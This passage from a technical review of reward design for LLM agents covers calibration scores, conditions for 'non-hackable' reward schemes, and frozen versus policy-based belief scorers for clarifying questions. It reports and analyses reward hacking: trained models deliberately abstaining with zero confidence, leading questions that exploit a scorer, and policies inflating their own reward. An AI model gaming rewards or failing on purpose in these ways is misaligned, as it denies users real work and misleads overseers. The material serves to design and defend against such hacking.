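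| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. The model trained on correctness alone output a confidence above 0.9 for almost every answer. RLCR was also better calibrated than a setup that trained a second 7B model to predict whether the first model's answers were right (calibration error 0.07). On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's calibration error is still large, at 0.21.

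Most of the gain comes from the reward, not the instruction to write about uncertainty. When the correctness-only model received that instruction, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the written analysis had an error of 0.09.

### When the log version gives up

To check that the log score's flaw appears in training as well as in the algebra, Damani and colleagues built a small prediction game. Each draw selects one of five options with hidden probabilities. The model sees between zero and five past draws, predicts the next one and states a confidence. The prompt also allows it to answer "-1", which is never right, with a confidence of 0. With so few past draws, the model's chance of being right is usually well below 0.65.

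The model trained with correctness plus the Brier score predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. The model trained with the log score in place of the Brier score soon answered "-1" with confidence 0 on nearly every task. Its accuracy and calibration error were both 0, so it was the better model by calibration error alone.

Damani and colleagues then trained a log version on HotpotQA and found no sign of this behavior. Its accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for RLCR, and its calibration error was 0.07. They suggest that hacking depends on the data and model size.

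The choice of test may also have hidden some of it. The HotpotQA test questions came with both supporting paragraphs, and the model answers more than half of such questions correctly. A model that had learned to give up only when paragraphs were missing would have lost little accuracy on this test.

### Which combinations are safe

Tan and colleagues allow the value of a right answer to vary with the stated confidence. A reward scheme in their sense is a pair of functions: f(c) is the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) is the reward for a wrong one. They call a scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

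- **Interpretability:** f rises with confidence and g falls with it.
- **Proper scoring:** the expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability of being right.
- **Best effort:** the expected reward of an honest agent rises with its probability of being right.

They show that the first condition follows from the second, so it is redundant. They also define a weak version that allows ties. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is weakly non-hackable, because it never rewards failure but does not depend on the stated confidence.

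Their main theorem reduces the weak version to something a designer can check by hand. A scheme qualifies exactly when there is a function h with

f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c = h(c), h(c) ≤ 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0)

where f(0) and g(0) are the limits as confidence approaches 0. If h is strictly negative, the scheme is strictly non-hackable.

The condition on h makes honest reporting optimal. If the true probability is p, the expected reward changes with the stated confidence c at the rate (c − p)h(c). When h is negative, this rate is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p, so the best report is p.

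The condition on f(0) and g(0) removes any incentive to fail deliberately. Suppose an honest agent becomes slightly more likely to succeed. Its report p already maximized the expected reward, so adjusting the report has no first-order effect. The expected reward changes only because some wrong answers become right, and each of these changes the reward by f(p) − g(p). Since f rises and g falls as p increases, this difference is smallest at p = 0. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at p = 0, it does so at every p.

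This limits how heavily a designer can weight the Brier score. Suppose the reward is 1[correct] − k(c − 1[correct])². At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the scheme is safe only if k is at most 1. At k = 2, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1. An honest agent then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative below p = 0.5, so it should give up on any question it would get right less than half the time. A designer could create this incentive just by doubling the calibration term to improve calibration.

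A log score with weight k fails at every k if confidence can reach 0, because f(0) is minus infinity. If the agent can't state a confidence below ε, the score is safe as long as k is at most 1 / ln((1 − ε)/ε). With a floor of 1%, the largest safe weight is about 0.22.

The theorem also corrects a simple reading of the RLCR result, that the score must be bounded. Consider the scheme

f(c) = c, g(c) = c + ln(1 − c)

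which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. Its penalty has no limit: a wrong answer costs 3.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and more at 0.999. Yet it is strictly non-hackable, because f(c) − g(c) = −ln(1 − c), which is never negative. An honest agent earns p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which rises from 0 to 1.

The inequality proved by Damani and colleagues also allows this, since it limits only how much more a right answer may be penalized than a wrong one. A penalty that grows without limit for confident errors gives the agent a reason to avoid errors. The ordinary log score is dangerous because its penalty also grows without limit when the agent succeeds after calling success unlikely.

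Safe schemes can be built by averaging the rewards from simple quizzes. Each quiz has a threshold t and gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least t. The agent states its confidence once and answers every quiz whose threshold is below that confidence. Weighting all thresholds equally gives the Brier-log hybrid, and weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every weakly non-hackable scheme is a weighted average of this kind, plus fixed rewards for right and wrong answers, where the reward for a right answer is at least as large.

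The choice of safe scheme affects which errors the agent will tend to make. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 instead lowers the agent's expected RLCR reward by 0.04. Under the hybrid, reporting 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.05 and reporting 0.9 lowers it by 0.13, so an agent that is unsure of its own reliability should report too low rather than too high.

### Selective giving up in real training

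Tan and colleagues then trained small models under these schemes on four datasets of mathematics and reading questions. Like Damani and colleagues, they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can itself produce overconfidence. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, so the theory predicts that the model will give up most often in the right-hand column.

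| Reward | Both needed paragraphs | One | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + log, weight 0.19, with a confidence floor | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

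Only the two schemes that violate the condition lost a lot of accuracy. With a Brier weight of 2, the model lost about 16% of its correct answers on the easiest questions and 54% on the hardest. The log version lost most of its accuracy even on the easiest questions. The model trained on correctness alone was right on 63% of those, just under the break-even point of 65%.

Samples from the last training step with a Brier weight of 2 show how the model did it. On one question, all eight responses named the same production company with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. On another, six of the eight gave up with answers such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0, while two guessed. On a third, all eight gave up. Tan and colleagues picked these questions as illustrations, but other models' abstention rates fit the same pattern. Qwen3-4B abstained on 66% of the hardest questions when trained with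 the log version and 6% when trained on correctness alone.

When the reward was the Brier or log score with no task reward, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the 3B model's accuracy also fell to nearly zero with a Brier weight of 2 or a log weight of 1.

A scheme that permits hacking does not always produce it. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, did slightly better on the HotpotQA questions with the log version than with correctness alone, and Qwen3-4B showed no hacking on DeepMath. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model sometimes does already. Small gains in accuracy can also raise the reward even where total failure would earn more. With a Brier weight of 2, for example, the expected reward rises with p once p passes 0.25, although giving up earns more until p reaches 0.5.

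Not every fall in accuracy comes from hacking. Two Llama models collapsed during training under both safe and unsafe schemes, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the training method. The hybrid is safe, but it reached only 33% on the easier DeepMath problems, against 53% for correctness alone. Tan and colleagues found that models generally learn more slowly under schemes with heavier penalties for overconfidence, because these schemes favour low-confidence responses, which are less often right. A rise in abstentions with near-zero confidence, concentrated on hard questions, is better evidence of hacking than a fall in accuracy alone.

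Safe schemes can also give the agent very little incentive to try. Under the RLCR reward, raising the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, whereas a reward for correctness alone would add 0.05. This may be why Qwen3-4B trained with the RLCR reward abstained on 25% of the hardest questions, about as often as before training.

When the needed paragraphs are missing, "not enough information" is a reasonable reply, though the graders counted every abstention as wrong. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should abstain or guess in that case. A clarifying agent can also ask the user. If its reward favors giving up on hard requests, it loses the reason to ask when a question would be most useful.

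### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt*, also presented at ICLR 2026, uses a log score without a task reward, but it avoids the deliberate failure that the reasoning above predicts because it treats the answer as given. When the model chooses a confidence, its answer is already part of the situation, and training rewards the choice of confidence. A different confidence cannot make an existing answer wrong, so p is fixed and the model can raise its expected score only by reporting its confidence honestly.

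The reward design in *Rewarding Doubt* does nothing to improve the answers. Tan and colleagues group it with other designs that treat accuracy as secondary to calibration.

To test the effect of keeping the answer out of training, Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for correctness and rewarded it with the Brier score alone. When the training updates covered the whole response, accuracy fell to zero as the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When the updates covered only the uncertainty analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the calibration error was 0.08, worse than RLCR's 0.03.

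### Beliefs about intent cannot be made true by failing

In training, the designer normally fixes the user's intent before the conversation starts. This gives a belief about intent the same protection that *Rewarding Doubt* gets from an answer already written. Suppose the reward is

R = λ × 1[task succeeds] + α log₂ b(i)

where the second term is the log score from the last section, and λ and α are positive weights. If the agent botches the task on purpose, the true intent i stays the same and so does the belief score. The agent simply loses the task reward. This holds for any α, and it holds for the log score despite its unlimited penalty, so the limits on k above do not apply.

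The two kinds of belief differ in the example of two Sams and two reports. The agent has asked which report the user means and still doesn't know which Sam should receive it. If it acts now, it succeeds half the time. In this example, λ = α = 1.

| Choice | Log score on the intent | Natural-log score on the agent's own success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send to one Sam at random | −0.5 | −0.19 |
| Fail on purpose | −1 | 0 |
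| Ask which Sam, then send | 1 | 1 |

Asking is best in both columns as long as questions are free and the agent carries out the task reliably. On a difficult booking site, though, the agent might succeed only 60% of the time even when it knows exactly what the user wants. If the belief score applies to the agent's own success, asking and then trying earns −0.07, so failing on purpose becomes the best choice. An agent that plans to fail has no reason to ask what the user wants. If the score applies to the user's intent instead, asking and then trying earns 0.6, while failing without asking earns −1.

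A designer therefore has to check what each reward term measures, because some terms that seem to measure beliefs about the user depend on the agent's own behavior.

| Event that the agent predicts | Can the agent make it easy to predict? |
| --- | --- |
| Which intent on a fixed list is the true one | No |
| A goal that the designer wrote down beforehand | No |
| Whether the agent's own best guess at the intent is right | Yes, by making an absurd guess |
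| Whether the result will satisfy the user | Yes, by botching the task |
| What the user will reply to the next question | Yes, by asking something with an obvious answer |

The third row is the easiest to overlook because "the user wants the March report sent to Sam Ortiz, confidence 0.25" seems to express a belief about the intent. But if the score depends only on whether that guess is right, the agent chooses which event is scored. Under the Brier score alone, the honest guess has an expected reward of −0.19, while "the user wants a pizza, confidence 0" gets 0. Adding a reward of 1 for a right guess fixes this, as in RLCR. A score on the whole distribution over a fixed list doesn't need this fix.

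Even when the belief is about a fixed intent, its score can depend on task success if the designer multiplies the terms instead of adding them. Suppose the agent receives 1 + log₂ b(i) when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails. An agent that gives the true intent a probability of 0.25 and succeeds gets 1 − 2 = −1, so it would have done better to fail. The opposite rule, rewarding information only after a failure, can also favor failure, though it does credit an agent that asked good questions and then got the booking wrong. If the reward is 1 per bit after a failure and 1 for a success, an agent that has gained 2 bits receives 2 for failing and only 1 for succeeding.

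Scoring the belief too late can also reward a wrong action. Suppose an agent sends the March report to Sam Ortiz and the user complains. The complaint is evidence about the user's intent, so if the belief is scored after it, the wrong action can earn the same information reward as a question. Scoring the belief just before the agent acts prevents this. The designer also has to record the intent before the first turn. If the label is instead whatever the user finally accepted, the agent can change it by talking the user into taking the June report.

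A designer may still want the agent to state its confidence in its own work, for example so that it can hand doubtful cases back to the user. The full reward can then be

R = λ × 1[task succeeds] + α log₂ b(i) − β (q − 1[task succeeds])²

where q is the agent's confidence that the task will succeed. Only β has to respect the limit on paying for failure, and it must be no larger than λ. The weight α can be chosen separately, according to how much the designer wants to pay for information.

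## Choose the model that measures belief: the policy or a frozen copy

When the policy states its belief, it supplies the probability used in the belief score. Other designs score the likelihood of a written goal or a correct answer, and they need a language model to compute that likelihood. This model, called the belief estimator or scorer, can be the policy as it trains or a frozen copy of it.

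Using the policy as the scorer rewards the agent for questions whose replies inform the policy as it is now. With a frozen copy, the agent is rewarded when the reply would have informed the model as it was when it was frozen. The designer mostly wants an informed policy, but training can alter the scorer if the scorer is the policy itself.

### Where the published designs fall

Several of the designs come from work on search agents, because searching for an answer raises the same problem as asking users what they want. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang et al., 2025) rewards each search turn by how much it raises the policy's own probability of the correct answer. *A²TGPO* builds on this reward, and *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which searches to extend during training. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) trains an agent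 to pick documents to read, and measures the gain with a frozen model. *EDIT* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a model to grade exam answers and uses a frozen model to track its belief about the final mark.

| | Moving: the policy is the scorer | Frozen: the scorer's weights stay fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Anchored to the truth** | Wang and colleagues (IGPO); *A²TGPO*; *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*; Deng and colleagues | Li and colleagues (CIGAsk); Dou (CIGPO); Wu and colleagues (EDIT) |
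| **Not anchored** | Kong and colleagues (InfoPO); Zhao and colleagues (INTUITOR as normally run) | Zhao and colleagues (INTUITOR with a fixed scorer) |

*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* looks misplaced among the frozen designs. It does freeze a copy of the policy, but it makes a new copy at every training iteration, so the copy follows the policy almost exactly. It belongs with the designs whose belief model changes during training.

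### Stopping the gradient does not freeze the scorer

Deng and colleagues use the policy as the scorer "with gradients detached", and *A²TGPO* likewise describes the gain as a stop-gradient quantity, but stopping gradients does not freeze the scorer.

Write the reward for question Q as R_θ(Q), where θ stands for the weights that the policy and the scorer share. The gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

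∇ E[R_θ(Q)] = E[R_θ(Q) ∇ log π_θ(Q)] + E[∇R_θ(Q)]

Here π_θ(Q) is the probability that the policy asks Q. The term with ∇ log π_θ makes questions that earn high rewards more probable. The term with ∇R_θ changes the weights so that the same questions, with the same replies, score higher. Detaching the gradient removes the ∇R_θ term, so training no longer directly changes the scorer to raise the reward.

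The remaining term still changes θ, and the next step computes its rewards with the changed weights. How much this matters depends on the reward. INTUITOR rewards peaked predictions in the text that the policy writes. Reinforcing the most peaked outputs makes the policy's predictions more peaked, even when no gradient flows through the reward. INTUITOR still collapsed when trained with GRPO, which treats every reward as a plain number.

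A reward for the likelihood of the true goal is less prone to inflation. GRPO scores every question in a group with the same model weights, so a change that raises all the scores equally gives no question an advantage. The scorer still drifts as training changes the model for other reasons, but training doesn't push that drift towards higher rewards. This suggests that a moving scorer anchored to the true goal is more likely to become unreliable than inflated.

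### Deng and colleagues: paying for what informs the policy

The reward that Deng and colleagues use compares the log-likelihood of the true goal before and after a question and its answer. If the goal G is a text of L tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q the question and A the answer, then

R = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

Dividing by L gives the average change per token, so the reward isn't larger just because the goal is long. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to exchange size 6 sneakers for size 10 and pay with a particular gift card, but the agent doesn't know the payment method. If the agent asks for it, the customer gives the card number and the average log-probability rises from −3.26 to −2.62, a reward of 0.65. If the agent instead asks the customer to confirm the shoes they already specified, the average falls to −3.32, a reward of −0.05. Asking nothing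 gives a reward of exactly 0, so the agent scores higher by staying silent than by asking a useless question.

The division by L matters less than it seems. All the questions in a training group concern the same goal, so they share the same L, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it.

Deng and colleagues write that any sufficiently capable language model could compute these likelihoods. They chose the policy because it is being trained to reduce its own uncertainty, and they wanted the reward to reflect how its beliefs change.

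They tested the method on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent looks up and changes orders or bookings. They kept the agent, Qwen3-8B, fixed and trained a separate small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask a question after a tool call if one was needed. All the training data came from the retail tasks, and they used the airline tasks to test transfer.

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Questions per task |
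| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge model's ratings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the final likelihood only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the rise in likelihood | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |

An agent that received the user's full intent at the start succeeded on 18% of tasks, so the trained clarifier gave this agent nearly all the improvement possible from clarification. The clarifier also helped four other agents, and average success across all five rose from 23.6% to 27.3%.

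The differences are small in absolute terms. Qwen3-8B's gain is about two of 115 retail tasks and one or two of 50 airline tasks per run, averaged over three runs. The "final likelihood only" row is also puzzling. That variant drops log P(G | x) from the reward, but every question in a group shares the same x, so the term is constant within the group and subtracting the group's mean should remove it anyway. The two rewards should therefore train almost identically, and the 5-point gap must come from something else, perhaps from how each variant scores a decision not to ask, or from chance differences between training runs. If it is chance, the other gaps in the table could be due to chance too.

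The moving scorer showed no sign of collapse here. The mean reward rose steadily to about 0.15 by step 200 and kept rising after that. Deng and colleagues also plotted the "before" and "after" log-likelihoods separately, because a policy could increase the difference between them by lowering the "before" value. The "before" curve fluctuated without a trend, while the gap between the two curves tended to grow. But the changing policy computed both curves, so the growing gap could reflect better questions or a scorer that had learned to infer more from the same answers. Rescoring the saved conversations with the starting model would distinguish these explanations.

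### IGPO: the policy's probability of the answer

Wang and colleagues argue that using the policy in IGPO is practical because it provides a reward at every turn without an external reward model, human labels for each step or Monte Carlo estimation. Monte Carlo estimation takes a lot of computation because it samples many continuations from each turn to see how often they succeed. *A²TGPO* reports that using the policy takes only one additional forward pass over the answer per turn. These are good reasons for using likelihoods, but a frozen copy of the starting model offers the same advantages. GRPO set-ups with a drift penalty usually keep such a copy in memory already.

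IGPO's reward also differs from Deng and colleagues' in that it measures the rise in probability rather than log-probability, so it is a difference between two linear scores. This is harmless if the scorer is calibrated, because the average reward then equals the Brier gain, leaving length normalisation aside. But the linear score rewards overconfidence and the log score penalises it, which is a reason to prefer the log score when the scorer changes during training.

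### InfoPO: a change in the next action

InfoPO, the method of Kong and colleagues, needs no correct answer at all. After the agent acts and receives feedback, the policy computes the probability of the action that the agent actually took next, once with the feedback in the conversation and once with the feedback replaced by the words "No information found." The reward is the average difference per token:

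r = (1/L) Σ [log π(yₖ | history, feedback) − log π(yₖ | history, placeholder)]

where y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the next action. If the agent asks for the departure airport, hears "Oslo" and searches for flights from Oslo, the search would have been improbable without the reply, so the question earns a lot. If the agent would have done the same thing anyway, the question earns nothing.

Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the feedback and the next action, which measures how much the one depends on the other. They also prove a lower bound. If there are M equally likely intents and the agent identifies the right one with probability at least 1 − δ, its total expected reward must be at least

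ln M − h(δ) − δ ln(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ, in natural logarithms. For four intents and 90% success, that is about 0.95 nats, or 1.4 bits (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit, equal to 1.44 bits).

The bound shows that success requires some of this reward, but not that more of the reward brings more success, because an agent that reacts strongly to irrelevant remarks also has high mutual information with its user. The implementation also departs from the proof by substituting one placeholder instead of averaging the policy over all the replies the user might have given. The choice of placeholder seems to matter little, since four versions, including random tokens, gave mean rewards between 0.193 and 0.220.

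Since nothing anchors this reward to the intent, Kong and colleagues rely on the task reward to keep it useful. They multiply the information advantage by a gate that depends on σ, the standard deviation of the task rewards within the group:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(σ/T))

T is a constant. The gate is 0.5 when all the conversations in a group get the same task reward, and it shrinks as the rewards diverge.

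Their diagnostics on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-Bench, compared targeted questions, such as a request for an order number, with generic ones like "Could you tell me more?" With the gate, 58.8% of the 10% of turns with the highest information reward were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic. In a model trained without the gate, the shares were 32.3% and 31.2%, and generic questions received a higher average reward than targeted ones (0.27 against 0.24). Conversations also grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5. Without an anchor, then, the reward did drift towards encouraging more conversation rather than targeted questions.

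The gate restrains the unanchored reward only in groups where the task reward already distinguishes good conversations from bad ones. When every conversation in a group gets the same task reward, the task advantage is zero, so the information advantage is the whole signal, whatever number multiplies it. On τ²-Bench, 76% of groups were in this state early in training with Qwen2.5-7B.

The combination still works. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.455 across three benchmarks with InfoPO, compared with 0.410 for the best competing training method and 0.267 before training. With the information reward alone, it averaged only 0.312.

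### CIGAsk: a frozen scorer, with and without the reply

CIGAsk, the method of Li and colleagues, differs from Deng and colleagues' in two ways: the scorer is frozen, and the comparison keeps the agent's question on both sides. The reward for a question is

IG = log P_ref(y* | history, question, reply) − log P_ref(y* | history, question)

where y* is the correct answer to the user's request and P_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model. This is the same reference model that GRPO's drift penalty uses. For the ambiguous question about an operating loss carryforward, the agent asks which period the user means, the user replies that it is December 31, 2019, and the correct figure of 73,260 becomes more probable.

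Li and colleagues clip the result to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats. At the upper limit, the reply has made the correct answer about 7.4 times as probable, and any further increase earns no extra reward. The clip keeps one extreme value from dominating a group, but it can hide real differences. Dou reports gains between −17 and +29 nats in the document-reading task, where a limit of 2 would have given many helpful turns the same score. A tighter clip of ±0.5, combined with joint normalisation of the information and task rewards, left Dou's rewards with almost no variation, and only 2% of outputs were correct.

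The uneven limits can reward the agent for gambling. Suppose a vague question leads to replies that raise the log-likelihood by 2 half the time and lower it by 2 the other half. The true average is 0, but the clipped average is (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Limits of equal size on both sides would avoid this.

Li and colleagues tested whether freezing matters by training Qwen2.5-7B twice on PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about financial tables, changing only the model that computed the information reward. A third run, from a different comparison in the same work, had no information reward. F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

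| Scorer for the information reward | F1 | F1 where the agent asked | Ambiguous requests clarified | Clear requests clarified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen reference | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Current policy | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |
| No information reward | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |

Measuring belief with the current policy did much worse than using no information reward, and brought the model almost back to the 0.581 it scored before reinforcement learning. Most of the 0.188 gap between the frozen and moving scorers therefore comes from the moving scorer making the model worse. The frozen scorer improved on no information reward by about 0.05.

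The damage looks more like the result of a poor signal than an inflated one. If the policy had learned to inflate its own score, the reward should have climbed while the answers got worse, as self-certainty did under INTUITOR. The mean training reward in the moving run barely rose, from 0.47 over the first 100 steps to 0.53 over the last 100. With the frozen scorer, it rose from 0.62 to 0.78. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the mean combines all the reward terms, and a fall in the others could have offset a rise in the information reward.

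The signal could have become poor in at least two ways. First, the CIGAsk policy also learns to answer, and a policy that learns which year the training questions usually mean gives the correct answer a high probability even without the reply, so a good question adds less. Second, CIGAsk rescales the information rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1, so if the real differences shrink, the rescaling magnifies the remaining noise. Deng and colleagues' clarifier only asks questions and never learns to answer, which might be why its moving scorer held up. The ablation doesn't test either explanation.

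The size of the effect is also uncertain. Li and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed, and their recipe is sensitive to other settings. Changing the weight of a separate bonus for deciding when to ask, from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5, lowered F1 to about 0.70, a drop half the size of the gap between the frozen and moving scorers. A moving scorer with settings tuned for it might do better than 0.607. The result is good evidence that a moving scorer can ruin a run, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

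Dou's document-reading agent doesn't help settle this, since it wasn't compared with a version whose belief model changes during training. Dou gives three reasons for freezing: the reward doesn't drift as the policy changes, the drift penalty already uses the reference model, and the measurements are reproducible. Qwen2.5-3B reached an F1 of 0.518 with the frozen reward, while plain GRPO peaked at 0.430 and then collapsed into malformed output. But these are single runs with only two outputs per group, and Dou suggests that the benefit may come from having rewards that vary, whatever they measure.

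### EDIT: freezing a belief probe against gaming

The clearest statement of the case against a moving scorer comes from Wu and colleagues. Their model reads a mark scheme and a student's answer, reasons in steps and gives a mark. After each step, a belief probe adds the words that would introduce the final mark and reads off the probability of each possible mark. The average of the marks, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected mark m̂ₖ after step k. The policy receives a penalty when this strays too far from the true mark m*:

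penalty = (1/M) × (1/T) × Σ max(0, |m̂ₖ − m*| − β)

M is the maximum mark, T is the number of steps, and β is a tolerance of 0.5 or 0.75 marks that leaves the model some room to explore.

Wu and colleagues run this probe on a copy of the model frozen after supervised training and before reinforcement learning. They argue that if the probe ran on the policy being trained, the policy could reduce the penalty by shifting the readout instead of grading better. They add that the model is already a competent grader after supervised training, so its beliefs are worth using as a reference.

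A frozen probe's beliefs could stop matching the policy's as training changes the policy. Across 200 test responses, the mean KL divergence between the probe's belief and the trained policy's after each step was 0.026, and it stayed level from the first steps to the last. For a policy trained with plain GRPO from the same starting point, the divergence was 0.064, and it was larger in later steps.

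The low figure means that the frozen probe still described the policy's belief fairly well. The policy may still have exploited the probe. If it had learned to write sentences that sway the probe, those sentences would probably sway the policy too, since the two models are nearly identical, and they would still agree. The check also doesn't measure what a moving probe would have done, because the pressure to shift the readout exists only when the readout sets the reward.

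The belief penalty seems to help. Over three seeds, it raised agreement with human examiners on unseen biology questions by 0.021 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.030), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On history questions the gain was 0.012, and the interval included zero. These runs compare a frozen probe with no probe, so the argument against a moving probe rests on reasoning rather than on these results. Freezing the probe also doesn't fix a flaw in the penalty, which uses only the expected mark. A belief split evenly between 0 and 4 therefore counts as perfect when the true mark is 2.

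### What a policy can still learn about a fixed scorer

A frozen scorer rewards a given trick as much at step 1,000 as at step 1, so the policy has all of training to find it. INTUITOR's fixed scorer failed this way. The scorer that updated during training may have held up because the reward for any one trick changed along with the weights.

Anchoring the reward to the user's true intent rules out the crudest form of gaming, since a policy that doesn't know the intent can't write text aimed at making it more probable. The policy can still gain reward from text that makes any recorded goal more probable, such as a reply in the designer's phrasing.

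A fixed scorer can also reward failed conversations. Dou's agent earned an average of 2.97 nats on attempts with malformed output, more than the 2.10 it earned on well-formed wrong answers, partly because the malformed attempts were longer (2.0 turns against 1.3). An agent that finds good evidence and then botches the answer may deserve some credit, but Dou proposes excluding malformed turns to keep them from adding noise to the reward.

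### When the question raises the score by itself

The agent's own question is the easiest text for it to control, and the scorer reads it. The before-and-after reward splits into two parts:

log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x) = [log P(G | x, Q) − log P(G | x)] + [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x, Q)]

The bracket without A is the effect of the question alone, and the other is the effect of the reply. A question without a reply gives no evidence about the user's intent, so its effect on an ideal reasoner is zero. Deng and colleagues assume this when they derive their reward from Bayes' rule.

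A language model is not an ideal reasoner about text. Take the user who wants the March report sent to Sam Ortiz, and suppose the recorded goal is "Send Sam Ortiz the March report." The agent asks, "Is it the March report or the June report, and is it for Sam Ortiz or the other Sam?" The question contains nearly all the words of the goal, which makes the goal easier to predict. With some invented but plausible numbers:

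| Conversation that the scorer reads | Log-likelihood of the goal (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| Request | −14 |
| Request and question | −10 |
| Request, question and "Just do what I asked" | −10 |
| Request, question and "March, for Ortiz" | −6 |

When the user refuses to help, the before-and-after reward is still 4 nats, even though the question yielded no information. CIGAsk's reward is 0 because both sides of its comparison include the question. When the user answers, the before-and-after reward is 8 nats and CIGAsk's is 4, the part that comes from the reply.

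CIGAsk's comparison removes the direct effect of the question but creates a smaller loophole, because the agent can now earn more by making the scorer's no-reply prediction worse. Suppose the agent asks, "You want the June report, right?" Without a reply, a suggestible scorer might raise the probability of each of the two June intents from 0.25 to 0.4 and lower each March intent to 0.1. The reply then identifies the report and raises the probability of the true intent to 0.5. The gain is 0.32 bits if the user wants June and 2.32 bits if the user wants March. If both kinds of user are equally common, the average is 1.32 bits. The neutral question "Which report do you mean?" finds out just as much but earns only 1 bit. The surplus of 0.32 bits is the KL divergence between the warranted belief and the one the leading question suggested. Since KL divergence is never negative, misleading the scorer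 this way can only add to the average.

This trick doesn't work on the before-and-after reward, because its starting point is fixed before the agent says anything. A designer could therefore calculate both differences and use the smaller one as the reward. The agent would then earn 0 for the question that the user refused to answer and an average of 0.66 bits for the leading question, which is less than it earns for the neutral question. This requires one more likelihood calculation per question.

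Another option is to hide the agent's words from the scorer. In Dou's formula, the scorer conditions only on the original question and the documents the agent has read, so the policy can affect the score only through its choice of documents. This is harder in a conversation, because a user's "yes" means nothing without the agent's question.

### When to refresh the scorer

A frozen scorer also falls behind as the policy learns. If the policy learns to understand a kind of reply that the frozen model can't use, such as an internal project name, the question that prompted the reply earns no reward. Dou notes that the reward is only as good as the reference model's ability to give the correct answer a meaningful probability, and expects trouble with long or ambiguous answers.

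The scorer can also keep rewarding the policy for learning what it already knows. In the earlier example, the simulated users want the March report 80% of the time. Once the policy has learned this, asking which report they mean gives it 0.72 bits of information on average, but a frozen scorer that still assigns equal probability to the two reports gives a reward of 1 bit. The extra reward may be useful here, because real users may not share the simulated users' habits, so the agent should keep asking.

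The published frozen designs keep one scorer for the whole of training. Their runs last only 200 to 500 steps and penalise drift from the starting model, so the scorer has little chance to become outdated. For longer training, it is sensible to refresh the scorer rarely, and only on evidence that it has become outdated. A scorer copied from the policy at every step still changes with the policy, and even an occasional copy carries over whatever the policy has learned to exploit.

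EDIT's drift check can serve as the trigger for refreshing the frozen scorer. The designer sets aside some conversations with known intents and regularly compares the policy's beliefs about them with the scorer's. If the two increasingly diverge, their log scores on the true intents show which is more accurate. If the policy averages −0.6 bits and the scorer −1.1, the scorer is out of date and needs replacing. If the policy has the lower score, its beliefs have become worse, and copying it into the scorer would build the error into the reward. The conversations should come from a fixed source, such as the starting model or human agents, because the current policy's conversations may already contain text that sways both models.

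Before a new scorer replaces the old one, it should also give near-zero rewards for a set of exchanges that add no information, such as an unanswered question or a confirmation of something the user has already said. A copy of the policy that fails this test has learned the habits that freezing was meant to keep out of the reward. The designer can then train a replacement from the original model on conversations with known intents, without reinforcement learning. Changing the scorer also changes the scale of the reward, so a jump in the training curve at that point isn't evidence of a change in the agent's questions.

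## Pay for progress turn by turn

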